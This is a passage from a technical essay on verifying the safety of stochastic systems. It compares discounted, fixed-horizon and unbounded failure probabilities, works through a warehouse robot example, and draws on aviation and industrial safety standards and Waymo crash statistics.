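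*Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003) explains where the robustness comes from. Two runs of a system are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. A run that fails at step one million is then very close to a run that never fails, yet the first violates a yes-or-no safety property and the second satisfies it. Discounted safety gives a run that first fails at step k the value 1 − γ^k and a run that never fails the value 1, so these two runs get nearly the same value. The average value over all runs is 1 − p_γ. A tiny leak in the model has little effect on this average because it mostly produces runs that fail very late.

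*Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella, Henzinger, Majumdar and a fifth author, 2003) presents a discounted alternative to ordinary temporal logic, which it describes as "fragile" when the model is imprecise. It modifies a branching-time logic, a language for statements about some or all of a system's possible futures, so that every statement gets a number from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. "And" becomes the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger, and the logic discounts "always" and "eventually" by how late things happen. The algorithms for checking a statement take time polynomial in the size of the system, but for a Markov decision process the time can grow exponentially with the length of the statement.

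The robustness is limited if we score statements one run at a time, because no single level of model accuracy is then enough for statements of every nesting depth. The logic also allows scoring by working backwards from state to state. The two methods agree on a simple statement such as "a collision eventually happens", but they can disagree on nested ones. In the paper's counterexample, the system's first step leads to a marked state with probability ε and otherwise to a harmless dead end. Without discounting, "eventually marked" has the score ε. Adding another "eventually" wouldn't change the meaning in ordinary logic, but here each one raises the score towards 1 (or towards γ with discounting). If ε is exactly 0, the score is 0 at every depth. The effect is the same as with the leak, except that it grows with nesting depth instead of time. It doesn't affect p_γ, which needs only one "eventually".

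Later logics allow other discounting patterns. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) allows any weights that never increase and tend to zero, such as 1/(k + 1) for an event at step k. If the weights start at 1, they also describe a random shutdown, where the weight at step k is the probability that the system completes at least k steps. With weights 1/(k + 1), the system becomes steadily less likely to stop as it ages, and its mean lifetime is infinite. Even so, a leak of 0.0001 per step produces a discounted failure probability of only about 0.0008. An engineer who thinks a constant shutdown rate is unrealistic can therefore use other weights without giving up robustness.

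None of this shows whether later failures are less bad, and the obvious objection is that injuries and deaths are just as bad when they happen later. With γ = 0.99, a collision one week from now has a weight of about 0.00004. The owner would have to regard a guaranteed collision next week as no worse than a 1-in-25,000 chance of one now. A week later, when that same collision is one round away, its weight is 0.99. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is suitable for general use, for example as a model of human preferences.

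Discounting at the rate of interest makes sense when the damage is financial, because the owner can put aside a smaller sum today and let it grow to cover a later loss. This argument works for crushed packages but is much weaker for injuries such as crushed feet, where money only compensates for the harm.

Another argument for discounting is that delay has value. A worker who is hurt next year has had another healthy year, and a disaster that will kill everyone is better in a century than tomorrow. This seems right to me, but it supports only a very gentle discount. One year is a few per cent of a working life, whereas γ = 0.99 removes almost all of a collision's weight within a week.

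The most plausible reason to worry less about a distant failure is that someone may fix the bug first. De Alfaro makes a related argument about life expectancy, that an ordinary safety property counts as violated even if the system stays safe, on average, for much longer than anyone will use it. Both are good arguments, but they concern the chance that the system is repaired or retired before it fails, not how bad a later failure would be. They therefore lead back to the random shutdown, and the owner needs evidence that repairs happen at the assumed rate. They may not when a hazard gives no warning before the first accident, especially if everyone has stopped looking because the system has a safety certificate.

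Suppose the owner decides that harm loses 3% of its weight with each year of delay. The effective horizon is then about 1.7 million rounds, or 33 years. With δ = 0.0001, the error bound on p_γ is 0.994, so a discount rate that people might accept on moral grounds is far too low to make an imperfect model useful.

### When γ only makes the calculation work

The discount factor γ is often chosen because it makes the failure probability easier to compute, not because it represents anything about the system. To compute p_γ, a verifier solves an equation in which an unsafe state has value 1 and a safe state has value γ times the average value of the next state. If two guesses at the solution differ by at most d, applying the right-hand side to both gives results that differ by at most γd. Since γ < 1, this map is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the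 same solution.

Without the discount, the equation can have more than one solution. For the robot that always takes the fenced corridor, setting γ = 1 reduces the equation to the value of *working* being equal to itself, which is true of every number. With γ = 0.99, the value must equal 0.99 times itself, so it is 0. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount factor for this reason, in a method for robots that must reach a goal without hitting anything, and only afterwards interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues.

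This is a fine way to get an algorithm to converge, but the owner can't quote the resulting number as the probability of anything in the warehouse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that, for a fixed model, the discounted probability of reaching a state tends to the undiscounted one as γ tends to 1. But we can't tell from this limit how close the number is to p_∞ at the particular γ used in the program.

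What we can do is convert p_γ into a statement about a fixed horizon. Any failure within N steps has a weight of at least γ^N, so p_γ ≥ γ^N · p_N. In the other direction, failures within N steps have a weight of at most 1, and later ones have a weight of at most γ^(N+1). Together,

p_N ≤ p_γ / γ^N and p_γ ≤ p_N + γ^(N+1).

The table applies both inequalities to a robot with γ = 0.99 and p_γ = 0.01.

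| Horizon N | Running time | p_N is at least | p_N is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 17 hours | 0 | 0.027 |
| 300 | 2 days | 0 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 3.5 days | 0.0035 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 0.010 | 1 (vacuous) |

A p_γ of 1% therefore implies that the probability of failure in the first 100 rounds is at most about 2.7%. For 500 rounds the formula gives an upper limit of 150%, which rules nothing out. A better proof would not fix this, because a robot that is certain to hit someone in round 459, a little over three days after it starts work, has a p_γ just below 1%.

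We can say more if we know how the risk is spread over time. For example, if the risk is the same in every round, then p_γ = 0.01 corresponds to a collision probability of about 1 in 9,800 per round, and p_500 is about 0.05. But constant risk is an extra assumption about the warehouse, and the owner would need evidence for it.

An owner who wants a statement about 100 rounds is usually better off computing p_100 from the start. With δ = 0.0001, model error adds at most about 0.01 to the modelled value. An owner who starts from p_γ instead has to add 0.0098 for model error to the modelled 0.01 and divide the total by 0.366, which gives a bound of 0.054.

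### Discounted costs are a different quantity

A popular safety constraint in reinforcement learning differs from a limit on p_γ, despite their similarity. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable states or actions, and the learner has to keep the expected discounted sum of these costs below a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this constraint is popular because it is convenient. The cost sum has the same mathematical form as the sum of rewards, so existing algorithms can handle it with little change. They list it separately from a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode, which they describe as quite challenging to solve directly.

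Take the simplest cost, which is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and let D_γ be the expected discounted sum over an unlimited future. The first unsafe step alone contributes γ^τ, so D_γ is at least p_γ. If the system then stays unsafe for ever, the contributions add up to γ^τ/(1 − γ), and they can't add up to more. Hence

(1 − γ) · D_γ ≤ p_γ ≤ D_γ.

With γ = 0.99, two systems with the same D_γ can have values of p_γ that differ by a factor of 100. Suppose one robot has a 10% chance of bumping into someone in its first round and is harmless afterwards. Another has a 0.1% chance of breaking down in its first round and permanently blocking a fire exit, but is otherwise harmless. If each round in an unsafe state counts as 1, D_γ is 0.099 for both robots, but p_γ is 0.099 for the first and 0.00099 for the second.

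A limit on D_γ therefore limits the failure probability, but only in one direction and often loosely. If D_γ ≤ ξ, then p_γ ≤ ξ and p_N ≤ ξ/γ^N. A threshold of 1 or more does not restrict the failure probability. To guarantee a p_N of at most 1% over 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.99, the designer would have to set ξ to about 4 in 10 million, and the learner might reject many policies that are safe enough. Wachi and colleagues show that, without the discount, the probability of at least one unsafe step within the horizon is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. The designer can then set the threshold at 1%.

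The costs also have to be on the right scale. If a collision has a cost of 0.1, a limit of ξ on the sum guarantees only that p_γ ≤ 10ξ. If the designer assigns a cost to high speed but not to collisions, the limit guarantees nothing about collisions.

Convenience is a weaker reason for using cost sums than it was. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that a cost limit is not equivalent to a probability limit, even though a suitable cost function can make the first imply the second. Their training method can limit p_N directly, without a discount factor, by scoring each simulated run on whether it stayed safe throughout. They prove that, with high probability, training that starts from a safe policy exceeds the limit by no more than a margin set by the bias in its estimates and the number of simulated runs. They then used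 the method to train a humanoid robot's movements and a small drone that flew between waypoints without collisions, although some of the proof's assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

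## What does a fixed-horizon guarantee cover, and what happens when the horizon ends?

The fixed-horizon failure probability p_N counts every failure in the first N steps at full weight and excludes all later ones. A complete fixed-horizon guarantee for the delivery robot might read: "If the robot starts at its charging station with sound brakes and follows its current policy, the probability of a collision in the next 1,000 ten-minute rounds is at most 1%."

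Each condition in that sentence limits what the owner can conclude. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about verifying systems controlled by a neural network, includes in its definition of a system the starting states, the controller, the length of a step, the number of steps and the unsafe states at each step. New software gives the robot a new policy, so someone has to redo the calculation. The length of a step determines how much time the horizon covers. A thousand delivery rounds last a week, but a thousand steps of a motor controller that acts 50 times a second last 20 seconds. A calculation that checks the system only at the end of each step can also miss a drone that clips a wall and moves clear before the next check.

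Some guarantees hold for every permitted starting state and others only for most of them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a method that simulates runs from a sample of starting states and bounds the rate at which starting states lead to a failure by a fixed time. The method also limits the probability that this bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Even if the failure rate is at most 1%, the robot might be certain to collide whenever it starts in one particular loading bay, so the guarantee is no use to an owner who parks it there every night. Either kind of guarantee applies to the real robot only after its failure bound is increased by up to Nδ to account for model error.

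### Failure just after the horizon

Suppose the robot saves a log entry after every round and has room for 1,000 entries. In round 1,001 the memory is full, so the brake software crashes and the robot hits someone. If nothing else can go wrong, p_1000 is 0 and p_1001 is 1. So p_1000 gives only a lower bound on p_1001.

A failure can become unavoidable before the horizon ends but happen afterward. If a robot's brakes fail at the top of a ramp in the last step, it hasn't hit anyone yet, so the calculation counts that run as safe. The owner could also require the robot to end the N steps in a state from which it can safely continue. This stronger guarantee is harder to prove, and most fixed-horizon results do not include it.

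### A learned controller verified for seven steps

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed upper bounds on p_N for two controllers trained by trial and error. One kept a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right, and the other balanced a pole on a moving cart. Each controller was a neural network with three layers of 64 units. They assumed they knew the physics exactly and added one source of randomness, a fault that makes an action run twice with probability 0.2.

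The MOSAIC method groups the infinitely many starting states into boxes, such as "angle between 1 and 2 degrees, speed between 0 and 0.1". If the network's action differs across a box, MOSAIC splits the box until each piece has a single action. It then calculates a new box that contains every state the system could reach in the next step, and repeats this up to the horizon. The boxes and the fault probabilities form a finite MDP, and the highest failure probability in that MDP is an upper bound on the failure probability from every starting state in the original box.

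For the pendulum, the upper bound was 0 over part of the starting region, and 50 rounds of splitting the doubtful boxes revealed more safe areas. For the cart, the bounds were close to 0 over large parts of the starting region.

The horizon was seven steps for both the pendulum and the cart. In the standard version of the cart benchmark a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the guarantee covers about a seventh of a second. The pendulum calculation took roughly 50 minutes and needed up to 225,000 boxes, and the cart calculation took 30 minutes and needed up to 75,000. Each step can double the number of boxes, even before any splitting, because an action may run once or twice. In training, the same controllers ran for up to 1,000 steps at a time. The computation reached only seven steps, and Bacci and Parker leave longer horizons to future work.

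Larger networks make this harder. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that track sets of states are practical only for networks with up to hundreds of neurons, because the sets become too loose as the network grows. Methods based on simulation scale better with network size, but the number of simulations they need grows quickly with the horizon. In the paper's solution, a large network proposes a path and a small controller follows it, so only the controller needs verifying.

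### Where the horizon comes from

A horizon describes the deployment itself when something outside the calculation ends the run, such as a landing, a completed delivery, or a timer that cuts the power. Even then, the analyst has to choose the length carefully. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying aircraft systems, normally uses a flight of average length but calls for a better model when the average would be misleading. Its example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on a flight longer than average.

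An owner can also enforce a horizon by installing a timer that parks the robot after 1,000 rounds. The robot with the full memory would then never reach round 1,001, provided someone clears its memory before restarting it. But if the timer fails with probability q, and nobody knows what the robot does after the horizon, the owner can guarantee only a collision probability of at most p_N + q.

That extra term can easily be the larger one. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that a person will fail to take a required safety action 1 time in 10, or 1 time in 100 at best. With a p_N of 0.0001 and a supervisor who must press a stop button, the guaranteed limit on failure probability is about 1% at best. An automatic timer may do better, but HSE also wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. If the timer runs on the robot's own computer,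 the full memory could disable both the timer and the control system.

A guarantee may also use a finite horizon because it would be false over an infinite one. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) studies systems with unbounded random disturbances, such as Gaussian noise. Such a system will eventually leave its safe set with probability 1, even if the model is exact, so the paper defines safety over a finite horizon with a stated probability. This justifies using a finite horizon but doesn't justify any particular length.

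Every real system runs for a bounded time, but this justifies a fixed horizon only if the horizon covers everything the system will do, which may be far longer than one task. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. A passenger needs a guarantee for only one ride, but a city has to consider all of them. Retiring a car changes little for the city if the next car drives with the same software.

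### Adding up the periods

A guarantee for one period can cover many if the system can renew it. Let C be a set of certified states, and suppose that from every state in C the real system fails within N steps with probability at most p_N. The system survives the first period with probability at least 1 − p_N. If it begins the second period in C, it survives that one too with probability at least 1 − p_N, whatever happened earlier, because the process is Markov. After k periods, the probability that it has failed is therefore at most

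1 − (1 − p_N)^k,

which is about k·p_N while that product is small. The table uses a risk of 0.0001 per 1,000 steps.

| Total steps | Periods | Time for one robot | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 week | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.9 years | 0.010 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 19 years | 0.095 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 190 years | 0.63 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,900 years | 0.99995 |

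A fleet of 190 robots completes in one year the ten million rounds that would take one robot 190 years. The failure probability of 0.63 is an upper limit, which the robot reaches only if the risk is 0.0001 in every period. To lower the limit to 1% over ten million steps, the owner needs a p_N of about one in a million for each 1,000 steps.

The bound requires every period to start in C. A robot can finish a week without a collision and still end it outside C, for example with worn brakes. If this happens with probability at most r per period, we can count it as a failure and replace p_N with p_N + r. With r = 0.01, the bound after 100 periods is 0.64 instead of 0.01. Nearly all of the 0.64 reflects the chance that the guarantee has lapsed, not evidence that the robot is dangerous. If p_N and r are both 0, the bound stays at 0 forever, as for a system that remains inside an invariant set.

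The model also has to stay accurate. Renewal does not reduce the effect of model error, which is already part of p_N. Ten periods of 1,000 rounds have the same error bound as one horizon of 10,000.

### What re-verification can and cannot repair

Before each period, the owner can check that the robot is in a certified state and that recent data still fit the model, and take it out of service if either check fails. The renewal formula assumes both conditions. With these checks, the robot in the r = 0.01 example stops about once in a hundred weeks instead of continuing without a certificate. If stopping is safe and the checks are reliable, the bound after 100 periods returns to 0.01.

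The checks do not reset the accumulated risk. Ten thousand periods with a risk of 0.0001 each give a total risk of about 0.63, even if the robot passes every check. A check also can't undo an injury or rescue a robot that has no safe action left, so it has to come before either happens. The FAA uses "exposure time" for the interval between when an item was last known to work and when it is next known to work. A fault can stay hidden for that whole interval.

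Re-verification also cannot find a hazard that is missing from both the model and the new data. If the model leaves out the forklifts in the shortcut and the robot has not been there since, each Monday's recalculation gives the same wrong answer.

Engineers who maintain industrial safety equipment have a number for this. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, they estimate a "proof test coverage", the share of hidden dangerous faults that a periodic test can reveal. The rest remain until someone restores the equipment to as-new condition. Let c be the coverage, T₁ the time between tests and T₂ the time between full renewals. Ignoring repair time, a hidden fault lasts on average

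c·T₁/2 + (1 − c)·T₂/2.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the example of a shut-off valve whose test procedure omits a leak test. Leaks make up 15% of the valve's failures, so c is 0.85. If the operator tests the valve every year and renews it every ten, the average is 1.175 years, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the 15% of faults that the test can't reveal. Testing monthly would cut the average by only a third.

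The Association calculates that a complete protection system with three pressure sensors and two sets of valves reduces risk by a factor of 717 if its yearly tests are perfect. The factor falls to 295 if the tests find 90% of faults in the sensors, 98% in the electronics and 85% in the valves. An owner who relies on weekly re-verification of a robot should likewise ask what share of the possible faults the check could find.

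### Safety targets per hour

Engineers often specify a failure rate per hour instead of a probability for one chosen horizon. The FAA defines the "average probability per flight hour" of a failure as the number of times it is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flying hours. In practice, engineers usually take a flight of average length as the horizon, calculate p_N, and divide it by the flight's length in hours.

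The limit depends on the failure's consequences. A "catastrophic" failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have a rate on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for "hazardous" failures, such as those that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde to do better than the resulting one in ten million, and later divided that figure equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The limit applies to each of these conditions, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA adds that it is not a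 target for accident rates, and that meeting it is not enough, because a design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however improbable.

IEC 61508 has a similar scale. For equipment that works continuously or is needed more than once a year, it has four "safety integrity levels", which cover rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a billion hours. HSE notes that nobody can claim a lower rate than that. A dangerous failure need not cause an accident, because another protective system may still work. For equipment needed at most once a year, the standard uses the probability that it fails when needed, and the accident rate is that probability times how often the equipment is needed. If the pressure in the Association's example gets too high once every ten years, a factor of 717 means one accident in about 7,200 years, and a factor of 295 means one in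 about 3,000.

With a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. A fleet's expected number of failures is λ times its total operating hours. A robot with a failure risk of 0.0001 per 1,000 rounds (167 hours) has a rate of 6 × 10^−7 per hour. The table assumes continuous operation.

| Limit | Failures per hour | Probability for one unit in a year | Expected failures for 1,000 units in a year |
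|---|---|---|---|
| FAA "major"; upper end of the lowest IEC 61508 level | 10^−5 | 0.084 | 88 |
| Warehouse robot, 0.0001 per 1,000 rounds | 6 × 10^−7 | 0.0052 | 5.3 |
| FAA "hazardous" | 10^−7 | 0.00088 | 0.88 |
| FAA "catastrophic"; lowest rate under IEC 61508 | 10^−9 | 0.0000088 | 0.0088 |

The conversion loses all information about timing. Dividing p_1000 by 167 hours gives a rate of 0 for the robot with the full memory. But if the owner replaces that robot with an identical one after each crash, a collision will happen every 1,001 rounds, which is about 0.006 collisions per hour. The FAA guards against a related mistake. If a failure can happen only during landing, engineers have to divide its probability per flight by one hour rather than by the length of the flight. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would make the landing look ten times safer.

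### From one vehicle to a fleet

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for Waymo's benchmark of human drivers. At those rates, driving the full distance results in about 182 such crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers.

If each ride takes seven miles of driving, including the empty trip to the passenger, the probability of an injury crash is about 1 in 210,000 per ride. At the number of rides Hubbard reports for California in September, we should expect about seven such crashes that month. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to increase its fleet fivefold from about 4,000 cars. If the crash rate and the mileage per car stayed the same, there would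 be five times as many crashes, even though the risk to each passenger per ride would not change. Limiting the total number of crashes would therefore require the crash rate to fall as the fleet grows.

Covering all 271.3 million miles with a fixed-horizon calculation, at one mile per step, would require a per-step model error of about 4 in 100 billion to keep the error bound at 1%.

Road experience can't establish a rate of one in a billion per hour either. The 95% limit of 3/n for n collision-free rounds becomes 3/E per hour for E hours without a failure. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's total mileage amounts to 13.6 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that the rate is below about 2 in 10 million per hour. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take 60 billion miles without a failure, or nearly 300 years at the 4 million miles a week that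 Waymo has reported. Five times as many cars would still need almost 60 years, and after each software update it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

Aircraft engineers reach failure probabilities of one in a billion per hour by designing systems that fail only when multiple parts fail. If two independent parts each fail with probability 3 in 100,000 in a given hour, both fail in that hour with probability of about one in a billion. This works only if the failures are independent, and the FAA treats them as a single failure when nobody can show that they are. A second copy of a learned policy is a poor backup for the first, since a situation that makes one fail is likely to make both fail.

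The same dependence affects both how likely a fleet is to have any collisions and how many robots collide. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a collision risk of 0.0001 this week. If their collisions are independent, the probability of at least one is about 0.095. If the robots collide only when a single event, such as a faulty update, triggers a flaw they all share, that probability is 0.0001, but all 1,000 collide when it happens. The expected number of collisions is 0.1 in both cases.

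## How well do the bounded quantities approximate the unbounded one?

If the owner wants to know about the next N rounds, p_N is a complete answer, and its only error is model error, which is at most Nδ. Owners may also use p_N as an estimate of p_∞, reasoning that a robot likely to get through ten years of deliveries will probably never hit anyone. That adds a truncation error, the probability that the first failure comes after step N:

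p_∞ − p_N = Pr(N < τ < ∞).

If p̂_N is the value from the model, the total error |p_∞ − p̂_N| is at most the truncation error plus Nδ. A longer horizon reduces the truncation error but increases Nδ, so the best finite horizon balances the two. In the systems where we can calculate that horizon, we do better by not truncating at all.

### Both estimates are too low

Neither p_N nor p_γ can exceed p_∞, because p_N leaves out runs that fail after step N and p_γ counts a failure at step k as γ^k instead of 1. Reporting either as an estimate of p_∞ without allowing for the remainder therefore makes the system look safer than it is. For the robot that always takes the shortcut, both can be below 0.1 although p_∞ is 1.

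Verification software can make this mistake even when the user asks for p_∞. The usual algorithm, value iteration, computes p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on, and stops when one more step changes the result by less than a chosen tolerance. For the shortcut robot, p_1 is 0.001 and p_2 is 0.001999. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops at p_2 and reports a failure probability of 0.2% for a robot that is certain to collide. With a tolerance of one in a million, it reports 0.999, an error of 0.001, which is still a thousand times the tolerance.

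*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports that PRISM and Storm, two established verification programs, both returned 0.7248 for a small MDP whose correct answer was 0.75, with a tolerance of one in a million. They stopped too early because the computed probability changed so little at each step.

### Bounding the remainder in a known model

Quatmann and Katoen avoid this by keeping track of the runs that could still fail. Their method sorts the model's states into failed states, states from which failure is impossible, and undecided states. Let q_k be the probability that the system is still undecided after k steps. Only an undecided run can fail later, so

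p_k ≤ p_∞ ≤ p_k + q_k.

We can tighten this if we know that p_∞ is at most u from every undecided state, because the remainder is then at most u·q_k. To find such a u, let s be the undecided state with the largest p_∞. After k steps from s, the system has failed, can no longer fail, or is in an undecided state no worse than s. Hence p_∞(s) ≤ p_k(s) + q_k(s)·p_∞(s), which rearranges to

p_∞(s) ≤ p_k(s) / (1 − q_k(s)).

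We don't know which state s is, so we take the largest value of this ratio over all undecided states. The smallest value gives a lower bound in the same way.

Suppose that in each round on the shortcut, a new robot collides with probability 0.001, and with probability 0.009 the owner moves it permanently to the fenced corridor, where it cannot collide. After 100 rounds, p_100 is 0.063 and q_100 is 0.366, so the simple bound puts p_∞ between 0.063 and 0.43. The ratio after one round is 0.001/0.010 = 0.1, and because there is only one undecided state, p_∞ is exactly 0.1. With several undecided states, the ratios usually differ at first, and the program continues until the upper and lower bounds are close enough. On 130 test problems, the method was about 20% faster on average than an older method that also computes upper and lower bounds.

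These bounds are "sound" in the sense that the arithmetic is right, but their accuracy for the real system depends on the model. The program finds the states that can never fail by searching the graph of possible transitions, so the result depends on which transitions the model assigns a probability of exactly zero. If the model omits a gap in the corridor's fence, the program still certifies a failure probability of 0.1 to six decimal places for a robot that is certain to collide.

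### How quickly the remainder shrinks

Tkachev and Abate bound the remainder with two numbers, m and ρ. The first, m, is the smallest number of steps after which the largest probability of still being undecided, over all undecided starting states, is below 1. The second, ρ, is that largest probability after m steps.

A system that is still undecided after m steps faces the same odds again. After n steps it is therefore undecided with probability at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋, where ⌊n/m⌋ is the number of complete blocks of m steps in n. To fail for the first time at step i + 1, it must still be undecided after step i. Adding up these probabilities for every i from n onwards gives

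0 ≤ p_∞ − p_n ≤ m/(1 − ρ) · ρ^⌊n/m⌋.

The factor m/(1 − ρ) arises because each block contributes m equal terms, and the terms shrink by a factor of ρ from one block to the next.

In a chain with finitely many states, we can compute m from the graph by finding the shortest route from each undecided state out of the undecided group and taking the length of the longest of these routes. If every undecided state has a way out, m is finite and at most the number of undecided states.

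We must first set aside the states that can never fail, because if we applied the definition to all safe states together, the corridor would have no way out and m would be infinite. A finite m for the whole safe set would be worse, because failure would then be reachable from every safe state and the system would eventually fail. For continuous systems, Tkachev and Abate show under continuity conditions that m is finite once the absorbing sets are removed.

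If the system also makes choices, m and ρ must hold for the policy that keeps it undecided longest. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) proves this version and obtains the smaller remainder ρ^⌊n/m⌋, without the factor in front. The inequality p_∞ ≤ p_k + q_k gives the same improvement for a fixed policy.

In some systems, the lowest achievable p_N does not approach the lowest achievable p_∞, however large N is. For example, an agent picks a whole number, counts down from it one step at a time, and fails on reaching 1. For any N, it can pick a number large enough to avoid failing within N steps, so the lowest achievable p_N is always 0. But every countdown ends, so the lowest achievable p_∞ is 1. The example depends on having infinitely many options. With finitely many states and actions, the lowest p_N converges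 to the lowest p_∞ as N grows.

*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) gives a bound of the same form outside safety, for planners that maximise a regularised long-run average reward. If the planner knows the transition probabilities, the error from using a finite horizon shrinks by a fixed factor every m steps.

### The best horizon, and why not to use it

Suppose the trial instead takes at least ten rounds from the start. At every stage, the probability that it ends within the next ten rounds, in a collision or a move to the corridor, is at least 0.5, with equality at the worst stage. Then m = 10 and ρ = 0.5. The table adds the model error nδ for δ = 0.0001.

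| Horizon n | Truncation bound m/(1−ρ)·ρ^⌊n/m⌋ | Model error nδ | Total | Total with the smaller remainder ρ^⌊n/m⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.625 | 0.005 | 0.630 | 0.036 |
| 90 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| 140 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The total is smallest near n = 140, at about 0.015. With the smaller remainder, the best horizon is about 90 rounds and the total is 0.011. A better model, with δ ten times smaller, would lengthen the best horizon by only about 33 rounds, because the truncation error falls exponentially with the horizon.

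Truncation error is a property of the real system, so m and ρ have to hold for the real robot as well as the model. This is easy to check because the model is wrong by at most 10δ over ten rounds. If ρ is 0.5 in the model, the corresponding probability for the real robot is at most 0.501. It is harder to check whether the corridor is really safe. Tkachev and Abate show that if the failure probability from the supposedly safe states is at most ε, the truncation error grows by at most ε. But ε is itself an unbounded failure probability, which is what the owner was trying to estimate, and it is 1 if the fence has a gap.

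Now suppose the corridor is safe and the model represents it correctly. Then p_∞ is stable too. The real and modelled robots can behave differently only while the trial is undecided, which lasts at most m/(1 − ρ) = 20 rounds on average. Each of these rounds adds at most δ to the difference between the two failure probabilities, so the modelled p_∞ is within 20δ = 0.002 of the true one. This is a much tighter bound than 0.011 or 0.015. The term nδ is larger because it counts model error in every round up to the horizon, including rounds after the trial has ended.

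Truncation still gives a looser error bound than p_∞ itself when the trial takes longer to end. With ρ = 0.99, the trial lasts at most 1,000 rounds on average, so the error in p_∞ is at most 0.1. The best truncated estimate, at about 2,300 rounds, has an error bound of 0.33.

Discounting gives an even worse estimate because it reduces the weight of every failure, even early ones. In the original trial, p_γ falls short of p_∞ by at most 20(1 − γ), and the model error is at most about δ/(1 − γ). The sum of these two bounds is smallest at γ ≈ 0.998, where it is about 0.09.

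Truncation is therefore most accurate in systems where p_∞ needs no replacement. Where p_∞ is fragile because the supposedly safe states may leak, nothing limits the truncation error. I can see one exception, when the owner knows that the corridor is safe but the learned model has a leak there. The modelled p_∞ is then 1, while the modelled p_140 is within 0.015 of the truth. But an owner who knows this can delete the leak from the model and reduce the error to 0.002.

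### Planning with a deliberately short horizon

Research on reinforcement learning seems to make a better case for short horizons. People have long planned with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the true objective, to save computing time. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can also produce better policies when the model comes from limited data.

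The experiment used 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The true objective used γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. Each MDP was simulated to produce data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, with ten random actions per run. A model was estimated from each data set, and the best policy in that model was found for each of a range of discount factors. Every policy was then scored in the true MDP with γ = 0.99.

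The best planning discount factor averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every MDP. A second experiment used a planner that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

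Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With γ = 0, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so the transition model has no influence on its policy. As γ increases, more policies could be optimal under some transition model, so there are more ways for errors in the estimated model to make a bad policy look best. For 10 states and 2 actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies.

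Their theorem assumes n observations of each state and action and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − α, the value lost by planning with γ instead of the true discount factor γ* is at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √( log(2|S||A||Π_γ|/α) / (2n) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead and falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of the imperfect model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The bound explains why there is a trade-off but is too loose to locate the best γ. At γ = 0.5 and γ* = 0.99 the first term alone is 98, when no policy can lose more than 100.

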